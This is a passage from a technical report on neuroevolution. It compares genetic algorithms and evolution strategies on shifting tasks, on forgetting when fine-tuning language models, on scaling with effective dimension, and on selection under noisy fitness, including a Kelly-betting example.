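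This change also affected the width measurement. On MountainCar, the mutation scale fell to its lower limit of 0.00001 and stayed there for the second half of every run. The networks in the population became near-copies of one another, and selection no longer favoured those that could survive larger mutations. That explains the GA's narrow neighbourhood in the table.

The choice between the best member and the average network matters most when a population is diverse by design. Novelty search keeps some weak networks if they behave differently from the better ones. When Nisioti and colleagues added it to the GA, the best member earned more over the run in four of seven settings and about the same in the other three, but the average network did worse in five. On Acrobot and MountainCar, the average network's return was 173 to 293 points below the best member's. Novelty search would therefore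 help a user who can test every member after a change, but usually not one who needs a single averaged network.

### Finding a hidden path again

DeepSea is a harder test of whether a population can recover from a change. The agent moves down a 12-by-12 grid, going left or right at each step, and gets a reward only if it reaches the bottom right corner. It must choose correctly at all 12 steps, so an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 4,096 episodes. Each new task changes which action moves right in each cell, so the old solution stops working.

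The GA with novelty search found the rewarded path again after 57% of the switches, against 11% for the plain GA. Networks that miss the corner all score zero, but novelty search can still keep those that take different paths. Here even the average network benefited, with an average return over the run of 0.38, against 0.13 for the plain GA.

### Learning from easy to hard

A change of task can also help if each task prepares the network for the next. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) tested this with series of increasingly difficult tasks in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* Their evolutionary methods were NEAT, HyperNEAT, MAP-Elites (which collects good solutions with different behaviours) and CMA-ES (a version of ES that also adapts the shape of its noise). They didn't include a plain GA.

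In one series, the network had to output whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd. It started with two inputs and got another each time it answered every case correctly, up to six. CMA-ES and NEAT solved every level, but PPO never got past the first. When PPO trained on six inputs from the start, it solved the task perfectly. Its network could therefore represent the answer, so the series of changes caused its failure. NEAT did slightly worse without the easier levels.

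In another task, a simple round robot had to pass seven markers in a maze in order. NEAT reached about five on average, HyperNEAT and CMA-ES about three, and PPO only the first. Giving PPO the next marker's position did not help. MAP-Elites explored the whole maze but scored badly, because reaching the end without passing the markers in order earned little.

NEAT lost its advantage when the researchers replaced the round robot with a four-legged one, and it reached only the first marker. It could therefore build on earlier skills only when moving around was easy. Nisioti and colleagues acknowledge that they left out gradient methods designed for transfer, and they did not measure forgetting. The 2026 comparison included such methods and measured forgetting, but it used different tasks and mostly different evolutionary methods.

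### Do language models forget more with evolution strategies?

Fine-tuning a language model is also a change of task, and it should add a skill without damaging the many the model already has. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune models with billions of weights. They compared ES with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

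In one test, researchers trained a language model to give short answers, using either evolution strategies (ES) or GRPO, a gradient-based method. As an indirect measure of forgetting, they used the KL divergence between the trained and original models, which is zero if both give the same probabilities for the next word. At similar rewards, the divergence was 0.81 for ES and 1.59 for GRPO, even though only GRPO had an explicit penalty on divergence. The GRPO figure varied widely between runs. A low divergence on prompts about short answers also doesn't show that the model has kept its other skills.

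Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested an old skill directly and found the opposite. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 examples of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. With ES, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. ES also moved the weights about 1,000 times further than GRPO did, and the researchers attributed the forgetting to these large, widespread changes. They tested only one model, one training task and one old skill.

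The distance alone turns out to be a poor sign of damage. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that most of the movement is a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task. The distance ‖Δθ‖ between the trained and original weights then follows

‖Δθ‖² ≈ α²dT/N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the number of noisy copies. For a model with 4 billion weights, 100 iterations, 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075, the formula gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3, against 1.0 for GRPO. After four tasks of 100 iterations each, it had roughly doubled to 173, as expected for a random walk with four times as many steps.

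Random movement can still do some harm. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in sequence. With 300 iterations per task, ES learned each task best but clearly lost earlier ones, while with 100 it stayed fairly stable. Even with 100, ES's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. The result reversed on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions: ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

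Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set. Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, a much larger set of school maths problems. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times further than GRPO did, but the ES-trained models mostly kept their other skills. Averaged over five tests outside the training task, the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct rose with ES and fell with GRPO in all three models.

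The results for single answers are less favourable to ES. For the largest of the three models, average accuracy over six tests, including the maths problems, fell from 60.1% to 59.6% with ES and rose to 61.0% with GRPO. The overfitting explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from this comparison, which changed the training task, the amount of data and the tests of old skills together.

Qiu's group also replied in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of its five authors with the original ES paper. They describe the forgetting as a drift in performance that often reverses during further training, and report that gradient-based fine-tuning can cause it too.

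Differences in the number of iterations explain much of the disagreement. In experiments by Abdi and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues, the damage grew as training continued, and in the Countdown test most of it came after the new skill had stopped improving. Stopping ES early should therefore limit the damage, but also somewhat lower accuracy on the new task. It is still unclear how much of the damage would remain with a larger training set, because the studies with small and large sets tested different skills.

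## Why does the cost grow with the size of the network?

A mutation changes every weight at random, so only a small part of the change is in a direction that improves the score. The rest does harm wherever the score is sensitive to it. The more directions there are in which a random change does harm, the smaller the mutations have to be, and the less a genetic algorithm (GA) gains in each generation. The amount of computation needed therefore depends on the number of these directions, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

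### What one generation can gain

The estimate below is an original calculation, not a published result, and it uses a simplified picture of the fitness surface. Close to a given network, a change δ in the weights changes the fitness by about

g·δ − ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, so the first term multiplies each weight's change by its slope and adds up the products. H holds the curvatures, which describe how quickly a change goes from helping to hurting as it gets larger. The second term is therefore a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

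A mutation is δ = σε. The first term is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. The penalty averages ½σ² tr H, where tr H (the trace) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If many directions contribute, their random variations average out, so the penalty is nearly the same for every mutant and the mutants differ mainly in the first term.

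Let m be the average value of the highest of N random numbers from a standard normal distribution. For N = 1,000, m is about 3.24. The best of N mutants then changes the fitness by about

mσ|g| − ½σ² tr H

If σ is too small, the first term gains little, and if it is too large, the penalty takes over. The best choice is σ = m|g| / tr H, which gives a gain of

m²|g|² / (2 tr H)

An exact gradient step moves only along the gradient. If L is the largest curvature, a step of g/L gains at least |g|²/(2L). The GA's gain is this amount multiplied by m² and divided by tr H / L. The quantity tr H / L, the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one, is the effective dimension.

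Suppose a network has a million weights, of which 100 have a curvature of 10 and the rest have a curvature of 0.001. The curvatures sum to about 2,000, so the effective dimension is about 200. Half of that comes from the 999,900 low-curvature weights, which matter only because there are so many of them.

Now suppose 10,000 directions have a curvature of 1, all others are flat, and the gradient has a length of 1. The exact gradient step gains 0.5. The best σ for the GA is 0.000324, and the best of 1,000 mutants gains about 0.000525. The GA needs about 950 generations, or 950,000 evaluations, to gain as much as one exact gradient step.

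Larger populations help little. A population of a million raises m only to 4.86, so a thousand times as many evaluations give only 2.25 times the gain. The Deep GA also breeds from its top 20 networks rather than only the best. Their average is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, which cuts the gain to a little over half of what the best network alone would give.

The comparison is unfair to the GA in two ways. First, policy gradient methods don't have the exact gradient of the expected return, and they also need many episodes to estimate it. Second, the GA's evaluations can run in parallel. With 1,000 machines, 950 generations take about as long as 950 episodes played one after another.

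The formula also applies only to small improvements near a network that already has a useful slope, not to lucky finds such as the random network that could already play Frostbite.

### Selecting the best or averaging them all

Evolution strategies (ES) make better use of the same evaluations. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use the same model of slope and curvature to work out the gain from an ES update. With the best step size, it is about

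Nρ²|g|² / (2 tr H)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the copies' scores follow the gradient. It is close to 1 if the scores are free of luck and σ is small. The formula is the GA's with Nρ² in place of m². With 1,000 copies and ρ = 1, ES gains about 95 times as much as the GA.

Averaging the noise of many copies reduces sideways movement, meaning movement in directions other than the gradient. The part of each copy's noise that lies along the gradient adds up, while the parts in other directions largely cancel, so the penalty falls in proportion to the number of copies, N. The GA's best child, by contrast, keeps all of its sideways noise.

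The table shows how many generations of 1,000 evaluations each method needs to match one exact gradient step. The ES figures also include the loss from overshooting, which stops ES from beating the exact step.

| Effective dimension | GA | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | about 95 | 2 |
| 10,000 | about 950 | 11 |
| 100,000 | about 9,500 | 101 |

This may explain part of the gap on the humanoid, where the GA needed about 15 times as many generations as ES. The model predicts that the GA needs more generations, but nobody measured the curvatures of that task, so we can't use it to confirm the size of the gap.

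### Lower limits on any method that only ranks

The GA could use its scores more efficiently, but a ranking provides only a limited amount of information. Suppose the fitness depends equally on 10,000 directions, and the goal is to halve the distance to the best network, wherever it lies. Covering all the places where that network could be takes at least 2 to the power of 10,000 smaller regions, so the method needs at least 10,000 bits of information to identify the right one.

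Identifying the best of 1,000 networks gives about 10 bits of information, so a method that uses nothing else needs at least 1,000 generations, close to the 950 from the curvature formula. Identifying the best 20, without their order, gives 138 bits and lowers the minimum to about 72 generations. The complete ranking contains about 8,500 bits, so a method that used all of it could in principle finish in two generations. Theorists use this kind of counting to prove lower limits for methods that only compare scores.

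Other analyses reach similar conclusions for methods that use the scores themselves. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) cite 2015 work by John Duchi and colleagues for the classical result that the number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of weights. Dailey and colleagues trace the same expectation about ES to a 2012 paper by Kevin Jamieson, Robert Nowak and Benjamin Recht on how many queries derivative-free methods need.

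A 2019 analysis by Anirudh Vemula and colleagues, as Qiu and colleagues summarise it, compares searching by adding noise to a network's weights with searching by adding noise to its actions. With noise in the weights, the amount of search needed grows with the square of the number of weights, so doubling the size of the network quadruples it. With noise in the actions, it grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by 16. By this account, noise in the weights suits small networks and long episodes.

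These results apply to hard cases, where there is no prior reason to expect some directions to matter more than others. Learning could still be fast on a task where only a few directions matter.

### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

A search by mutation can follow the gradient without calculating it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for the simplest kind of neuroevolution, which repeatedly mutates a single network and keeps each mutation unless it raises the loss.

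Half of the mutations move the network up the gradient, and the algorithm rejects them. The other half move it down the gradient by an average of 0.80σ, so the average over all mutations is 0.40σ. In directions perpendicular to the gradient, accepted mutations are equally likely to go either way, so their average is zero. Averaged over many runs, the network therefore moves straight down the gradient, by a distance that doesn't depend on the steepness of the slope.

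The paper also covers a version that keeps a worse network with probability exp(−βΔU) when the loss rises by ΔU. On average, this version moves the network as ordinary gradient descent would with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that learned a sine curve. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent in a network with 90 weights, and so did the average of 100 runs in one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. The match got worse as the mutations got larger.

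The match with gradient descent applies to the average path, not to the computation needed to follow it. In the network with 7,489 weights, a mutation moves the weights 0.40σ along the gradient on average, but typically about 60σ perpendicular to it, or 150 times as far. The perpendicular movement cancels out only when averaged over many runs or many steps, and these account for the computation.

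The proof also does not cover the Deep GA. It applies to a single network rather than a population whose members compete, and Whitelam and colleagues state that more complicated schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. It also requires a loss that is the same every time it is measured, whereas a policy's return varies by chance.

### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

ES can train a language model with billions of weights using a few dozen copies, which would be impossible if every weight mattered equally. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies to train models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, changing all the weights. They trained the models on Countdown, a task of reaching a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. Earlier ES work on networks with at most a few million weights had often used a thousand copies or more.

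The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved. GRPO compared 30 answers to each question. All methods used the same number of training evaluations.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
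| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on all seven models, gaining an average of 36.4 percentage points, against 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. In most cases it reached the gradient methods' final level with less than a fifth of the evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each PPO and GRPO run but used the same settings for every ES run, so tuning does not explain the lead. However, these results come from one puzzle task, and an ES-tuned model can lose other skills if training runs too long.

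Training from scratch needs much larger populations. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made such populations practical by simplifying the noise. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, ordinary noise takes a million random numbers per copy. The paper's method multiplies a random column of 1,000 numbers by a random row of 1,000, which changes all million weights using only 2,000 random numbers. Many copies can then share most of the computation, and at large populations the method trains billion-weight models about 100 times faster than ordinary ES.

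Sarkar and colleagues used this method to train a small language model from random weights, with populations of 2 to 1,048,576. The model calculates only with whole numbers, which makes backpropagation difficult. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a Transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by backpropagation with plain gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, and both scores are weak, since good language models reach well under 2 bits per byte. The experiment shows that ES can train a language model from random weights, but ES needed large populations to do so, unlike in fine-tuning.

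They also found that for the ES update to keep matching the gradient as networks grow, the noise size σ has to shrink faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights. A network with 100 times as many weights therefore needs a σ more than ten times smaller. With larger noise, the copies land too far from the starting network for the slope there to predict their scores.

### Why so few copies are enough

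Liang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning has much curvature in only a few directions, and that their number does not grow in proportion to the model. If they are right, the effective dimension stays modest however many weights the model has.

Their toy example has 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and 112 with a curvature of 0.05. The curvatures sum to 21.6, so the effective dimension is 21.6. In simulations, ES quickly improved along the 16 steep directions, then random drift in the flat ones slowly lowered the reward. Using more copies per round reduced this decline. Reward rose and fell in the same way in real runs on 100 school maths problems, with both ES and GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured the same kind of drift in ES-tuned models.

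Liang and colleagues then tested whether larger models need more randomly changed copies. They used Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three tasks: school maths, science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. For each model and task, they made 240 copies and estimated how much the best of N copies improved the score. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies for every model size.

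The levelling off is weak evidence, as Liang and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the best of N random numbers grows slowly with N anyway. For a normal distribution, it averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean with 30 draws and 2.25 with 50. Two other results are more informative. The curves did not shift towards larger populations as the models grew, and a small enough σ still gave improvements at 7 billion weights. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvatures, so the effective dimension of these tasks remains unknown.

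Other findings are consistent with this. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning a pretrained model within a space of few dimensions can work as well as adjusting all of its weights. The intrinsic dimension is the number of adjustable values that are enough to learn the task and, unlike the effective dimension, does not involve curvature. *CurvZO* (2026), a method for fine-tuning without backpropagation, concentrates its changes on a tiny subset of weights, on the grounds that curvature in language models is very uneven. It scores each weight by an estimate of the squared slope, as a proxy for curvature.

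### Learning from copies that are all worse

Dailey and colleagues found that ES can keep improving a model even when none of its copies beats the original. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, using 30 copies, a σ of 0.001 and the same 800 problems in each round. Early on, many copies scored higher than the original. Partway through training, none did, but the model kept improving.

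In 7 billion dimensions, the lengths of two random noise patterns differ by only about one part in 100,000, so all the copies are about equally far from the original model and lose about the same amount from curvature. ES subtracts the average score before weighting the copies, which removes this shared loss. The remaining differences show which noise patterns point in a better direction. The update is a much shorter step than the noise added to each copy, so it loses little from curvature.

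Even so, the original model moves mostly in irrelevant directions. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the formulas give about 15,000 units of movement in those directions for every unit along the gradient. Averaging reduces this movement, and what remains is tolerable because most of those directions are nearly flat, meaning that moving along them barely changes performance.

Smaller noise produced copies that beat the original, but training went worse. With a σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, the copies' scores were so close together that small irregularities in the score hid the effect of the gradient.

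A GA's child is the same network that it tested, so the full penalty applies to the child. In the simple model, the best child beats its parent only if σ is less than 2m|g| / tr H. With a larger σ, the Deep GA's elite would stay the same from one generation to the next, while ES could still learn. To get better children, the GA would have to use smaller mutations, whose effects are harder to tell apart.

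Dailey and colleagues also tried a method closer to a GA. They picked the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging, shrank that copy's noise pattern to the size of a normal ES update and applied it. This improved the model over 500 rounds, but clearly less than averaging did. A GA doesn't shrink the noise, so it would probably do even worse.

With a fixed step size, the gain per ES update stopped growing at about 30 copies, which helps explain why small populations are enough. Once there are enough copies to make the penalty small, adding more doesn't increase the gain unless the step also gets longer. In the formula with the best step size, the gain keeps rising in proportion to N. A population of 30 is therefore enough to make progress, but may not be enough to make it as fast as possible.

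### Good networks close to a pretrained one

Even without averaging, random changes can improve a large pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random change with a σ of 0.001 raises a model's score by a given margin. They tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and the share of improving changes rose steadily with model size. Most of these changes help only with some tasks, so one that improves maths may hurt chemistry. This specialisation was also stronger in larger models.

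RandOpt is a training method based on this finding. In a single round, it makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on a small set of problems and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and the most common answer is used. On most tasks, which covered maths, programming, writing and chemistry, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training compute. On questions about images, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model from 56.6% to 69.0%. On Countdown, RandOpt took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight model, and reached 70% accuracy.

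Much of this gain comes from voting, since the best single copy did much worse than 50 copies voting. The comparison with GRPO and PPO also favoured RandOpt, because models trained with those methods answered each question only once in the main results. When GRPO, PPO and ES could also vote over 50 answers, their accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79%.

Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. For a 3-billion-weight model on school maths problems, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Gan and Isola point out that GRPO also gained much of its score from better formatting.

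### What pretraining changes

RandOpt's score stayed near zero when the starting network had not been pretrained, whatever its size. It also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights, and gained little with a model of 0.5 billion weights.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, 1,000 random changes barely changed the shape of its predictions, and none came close to the test curve, a straight line. After pretraining on waves, lines and several other shapes, the changed copies produced many different plausible continuations, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining only on lines, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes could not improve it.

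A pretrained network has already learned the components of many behaviours, and a small random change can shift the balance between them. A randomly initialised network has to build these components over many steps, and the useful next step depends on what it has already built. The GA's first generation can therefore contain good solutions if it starts from a pretrained network, but usually does not if it starts from a random one and the task is hard.

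Evolution can work from a random start. Dailey and colleagues also trained a 60,000-weight network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits, using ES with only 16 copies. The starting point matters when the network is large and the task needs skills that no random network has. Sarkar and colleagues' language model met both conditions, and it needed a large population.

Nearby improvements also run out as training continues. Gan and Isola measured copies of the model before any fine-tuning, when many random changes still help. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, better copies were common at first but later disappeared. RandOpt's gains also level off with larger models and more copies, and Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require a more structured search.

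### Has a genetic algorithm done the same?

RandOpt is the closest of these experiments to a GA. It mutates one network several thousand times and keeps the top 50, which is one generation of truncation selection. But it produces no offspring from the selected networks, and it combines their outputs by vote instead of narrowing them to a single policy. It shows that selection works well for one round near a good starting point, but not what further rounds would add.

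Over many rounds, ES produced the large gains, and selecting the best of 30 copies did worse than averaging them. The closest test of an actual GA is much smaller. Qiu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a GA to fine-tune about 9.5 million weights of a language model, and the GA did worse than Adam, a standard gradient method.

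## What happens when fitness includes luck?

The estimates above assumed that a score measures a network's quality exactly. In most tasks, the score is a realised return, which also depends on luck, such as an easy start, a good hand of cards or a rise in price. A genetic algorithm (GA) that keeps the highest scores therefore keeps lucky networks along with good ones. In some tasks, it also favours networks that take large risks, because they outscore careful ones when they get lucky.

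### How much of a winner's lead is real

Suppose the expected returns of the networks in one generation have a standard deviation of s, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of t to each evaluation. Averaging k evaluations of the same network cuts the error's standard deviation to t/√k. The averages then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²/k), where s² comes from differences in quality and t²/k comes from luck.

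If both parts follow a normal distribution, the top 2% of networks, the share that the Deep GA keeps for Atari, score on average 2.42 of these standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction of that lead, s²/(s² + t²/k), comes from quality. The survivors' average true improvement is therefore

2.42 · s² / √(s² + t²/k)

Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of a parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. The table gives the result for s = 1 and t = 10, where luck varies ten times as much as quality.

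| Evaluations per network | Apparent lead of the top 2% | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.31 |

After one evaluation each, the survivors seem to be 24 points better than the average network, but 99% of that lead disappears when they play again. Luck could quite possibly spread scores ten times as widely as skill does late in training, when small mutations produce children that are nearly equally good.

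*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports that luck inflated fitness scores in a search that used NEAT to evolve combinations of small language models for writing code. The search scored each candidate once per generation on 25 problems, so solving one by luck added 4 percentage points. Scores fell by 5–7% when averaged over five runs. The candidate that did best on retesting did not come from the search with the highest reported fitness.

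### Test again or breed again?

One generation with a hundred evaluations per network takes as much computation as a hundred generations with one evaluation each. If every noisy generation gained 0.24 points and lost nothing, the hundred generations would gain 24 points and the single generation 1.71, so noisy selection would be the better use of computation.

But if mutation makes the average child 0.5 points worse than its parent, the 0.24 points that selection gains with one evaluation per network are not enough to compensate, and the population gets worse every generation. Five evaluations per network are just enough to offset the loss. For a given total number of evaluations, progress is fastest at about 15 per network, where each generation gains about 0.37 points. A noisy task therefore has a minimum number of evaluations per network below which the population gets worse, and this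 minimum rises with the harm that mutations do.

A larger population can also help. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, call this implicit sampling, and they call evaluating each candidate several times explicit sampling. Implicit sampling works if similar networks have similar quality, because the scores of a network's close relatives then also carry information about the network itself. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) tests the effect in simulations of a simple evolutionary method. Strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but large ones much less, and the best population size grew with the noise.

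### Elites that survive by luck

An elite passes into the next generation unchanged, so a lucky score can do lasting harm if the algorithm stores it instead of retesting the network. Suppose a mediocre network scores 500 in a game where good networks average 300. It remains an elite until another network gets an even luckier score. Flageat and Cully describe this problem in MAP-Elites, whose final collection on noisy tasks consists mostly of lucky solutions that do worse when retested.

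The Deep GA avoids the problem by playing 30 extra games with each elite candidate, including the previous elite. With s = 1 and t = 10, the highest scorer of 1,000 networks after one game has a true skill only about 0.32 points above average. The candidate with the best average over the 30 extra games is about 1.0 above average. Playing 30 more games with every network would take 100 times as many extra games. The other parents are still selected on the score of a single game. In their earlier humanoid experiments, Such and colleagues chose the elite without extra episodes, though they doubt that this changed the results much.

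Retesting can also slow the search. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analyse an algorithm with one parent and one child, where the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Candidates are strings of n zeros and ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring. If the algorithm rescores the parent at every step, it finds the best string in a reasonable time only when noise is very rare, at a rate of about (log n)/n² or less. If it keeps the parent's first score, it finds the best string in a number of steps proportional to n², as it would without noise, even when noise affects a fixed share of evaluations.

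This happens because a random flip raises the score in this puzzle only if it hits the first zero, which happens at most once in n noisy evaluations, while many other flips lower it. Each retest of a good parent is another chance for it to score badly and be replaced by a worse child. But lucky returns are common in games and markets, so storing a lucky score without retesting is the greater danger there.

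### The same luck for everyone

Luck distorts the ranking only when it differs between networks. If every network plays the same deal of cards, a bad deal lowers all the scores but mostly preserves their order. If 99% of the variance due to luck is common to all networks and t = 10, the part that still affects the ranking has a standard deviation of only 1. Selection then works as well with one evaluation per network on shared draws as with 100 on separate draws. A simulator can share draws with no extra computation by using the same random seed for every network.

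When all networks face the same random draws, the remaining error comes from how well those draws happen to suit each network, and repeating the test with the same draws does not reduce it. If the seeds never change, the population adapts to them. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), which evolves networks that also learn during their lifetimes, therefore scores each network on ten trials with different seeds and picks new seeds every 50 generations.

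### Betting on a favourable coin

In the examples so far, luck only slowed the search, but in betting it also changes which policy the search tends to select. The calculation below is original to this report and relies on the standard theory of repeated bets.

A coin lands in the bettor's favour 60% of the time and pays even money. A policy bets a fixed fraction f of its wealth in each of T rounds, starting with wealth of 1. If it wins W rounds, the logarithm of its final wealth is

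W · ln(1 + f) + (T − W) · ln(1 − f)

Setting the slope with respect to f to zero gives 2W/T − 1 as the best fraction for that run. In a typical run, the policy wins 60% of the rounds, so the best fraction is 0.2, which is called the Kelly fraction after John Kelly's 1956 work. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) cites Leo Breiman's 1961 proof that, as the rounds go on, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of anyone who bets in an essentially different way grows without limit.

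Now let a GA evolve f. Each policy gets its own run of flips, and the top 2% by final wealth survive. The number of wins has a standard deviation of 0.49√T, and the luckiest 2% of policies have at least 2.05 standard deviations more wins than expected. The fraction that does best at that level of luck is

f ≈ 0.2 + 0.98 · 2.05/√T

Once the population has settled near this fraction, no other fraction has a better chance of reaching the top 2%. For T = 100, this fraction is about 0.40, twice the Kelly fraction. The table shows the final wealth of four policies in a typical run with 60 wins and in a lucky run with 70. About one policy in 40 wins 70 times or more.

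| Fraction bet | Wealth after 60 wins in 100 | Wealth after 70 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 432 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 3,745 |
| 0.6 | 0.0002 | 224 |

A policy that bets a fraction 0.4 of its money typically loses about a fifth of it, even though the coin favours the policy. Selection keeps only the policies that had lucky runs, so the survivors are rich. Their children inherit the betting fraction but not the luck, so they typically lose money too.

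Longer runs bring the favoured fraction closer to Kelly's. For T = 10,000 it is 0.22, and wealth typically grows 1% more slowly per round than with the Kelly fraction. Over 10,000 rounds, this difference reduces typical final wealth to about an eighth of the Kelly bettor's.

The Kelly fraction is the right target only for some tasks. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, explain that it applies when gains and losses are proportional to current wealth. If the stakes don't depend on the bettor's wealth, maximising the average profit is best in the long run. People also differ in how much risk they want. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that maximising long-run growth is optimal only for investors who value each percentage gain equally, whatever their wealth. Tal and Tran note that many gamblers and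 investors bet less than the Kelly fraction to avoid large temporary losses.

### Wealth, log wealth and averages

Scoring policies by the logarithm of their wealth does not change the ranking of single runs, so the GA still favours a fraction of 0.40, even though the Kelly fraction maximises expected log wealth.

Taking the log of wealth does matter for a policy gradient, which uses the size of each reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained PPO on a similar game with a fair coin, where a win pays 50% of the stake and a loss costs 40%. The Kelly fraction is 0.25, but betting everything maximizes expected wealth. They tested each trained policy in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, starting with a wealth of 100. Median final wealth was 0.00025 when the reward was the change in wealth and 5,645 when it was the change in log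 wealth.

PPO with ordinary rewards did learn to earn a high average, but that average came from a few enormous wins. Its policy averaged about 48,000 over a million test runs, compared with 15,883 over 100 runs for the policy trained on logs.

A GA can average wealth over many runs of each policy. For the 60% coin, expected final wealth is (1 + 0.2f)ᵀ, which is highest at f = 1. After 100 rounds, a policy that bets everything has an expected wealth of about 83 million. But it ends with nothing unless it wins all 100 rounds, which has a probability of about one in 15 billion trillion.

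No practical number of runs would include such a win. In practice, the luckiest run makes up most of the average, and adding runs raises the chance of an extreme one. With 100 runs per policy, the favoured fraction rises from 0.40 to roughly 0.55, and with a million it reaches roughly 0.7. In a five-round game, a bettor who stakes everything wins every round 8% of the time, and a thousand runs are enough to push the search close to betting everything. Extra evaluations made selection more accurate in the earlier example, but here they lead to riskier policies because they measure the wrong quantity more accurately.

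Averaging log wealth over k runs of T rounds does lead to the Kelly fraction as kT grows. The average log wealth of 100 runs of 100 rounds depends only on the total number of wins in 10,000 flips, just as it does for one run of 10,000 rounds. The favoured fraction is therefore 0.2 + 2.01/√(kT), or 0.22 in both cases. Getting within 0.01 of the Kelly fraction takes about 40,000 flips per policy in each generation.

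### When every policy sees the same flips

If all policies bet on the same 100 flips, none is luckier than another, so the upward pull on bet size disappears. The policy that ends up richest is the one that bets a fraction 2W/T − 1 of its money, where W is the number of wins in T flips. This fraction averages 0.2, the Kelly fraction, with a standard deviation of 0.98/√T, or about 0.10 for 100 flips. With 65 wins the survivors bet about 0.3, and with 55 about 0.1. If the GA draws new flips every generation and mutations are small, these errors largely cancel and the population stays near the Kelly fraction. An experiment with evolved investors may therefore find or miss the Kelly fraction depending on whether the investors share a market.

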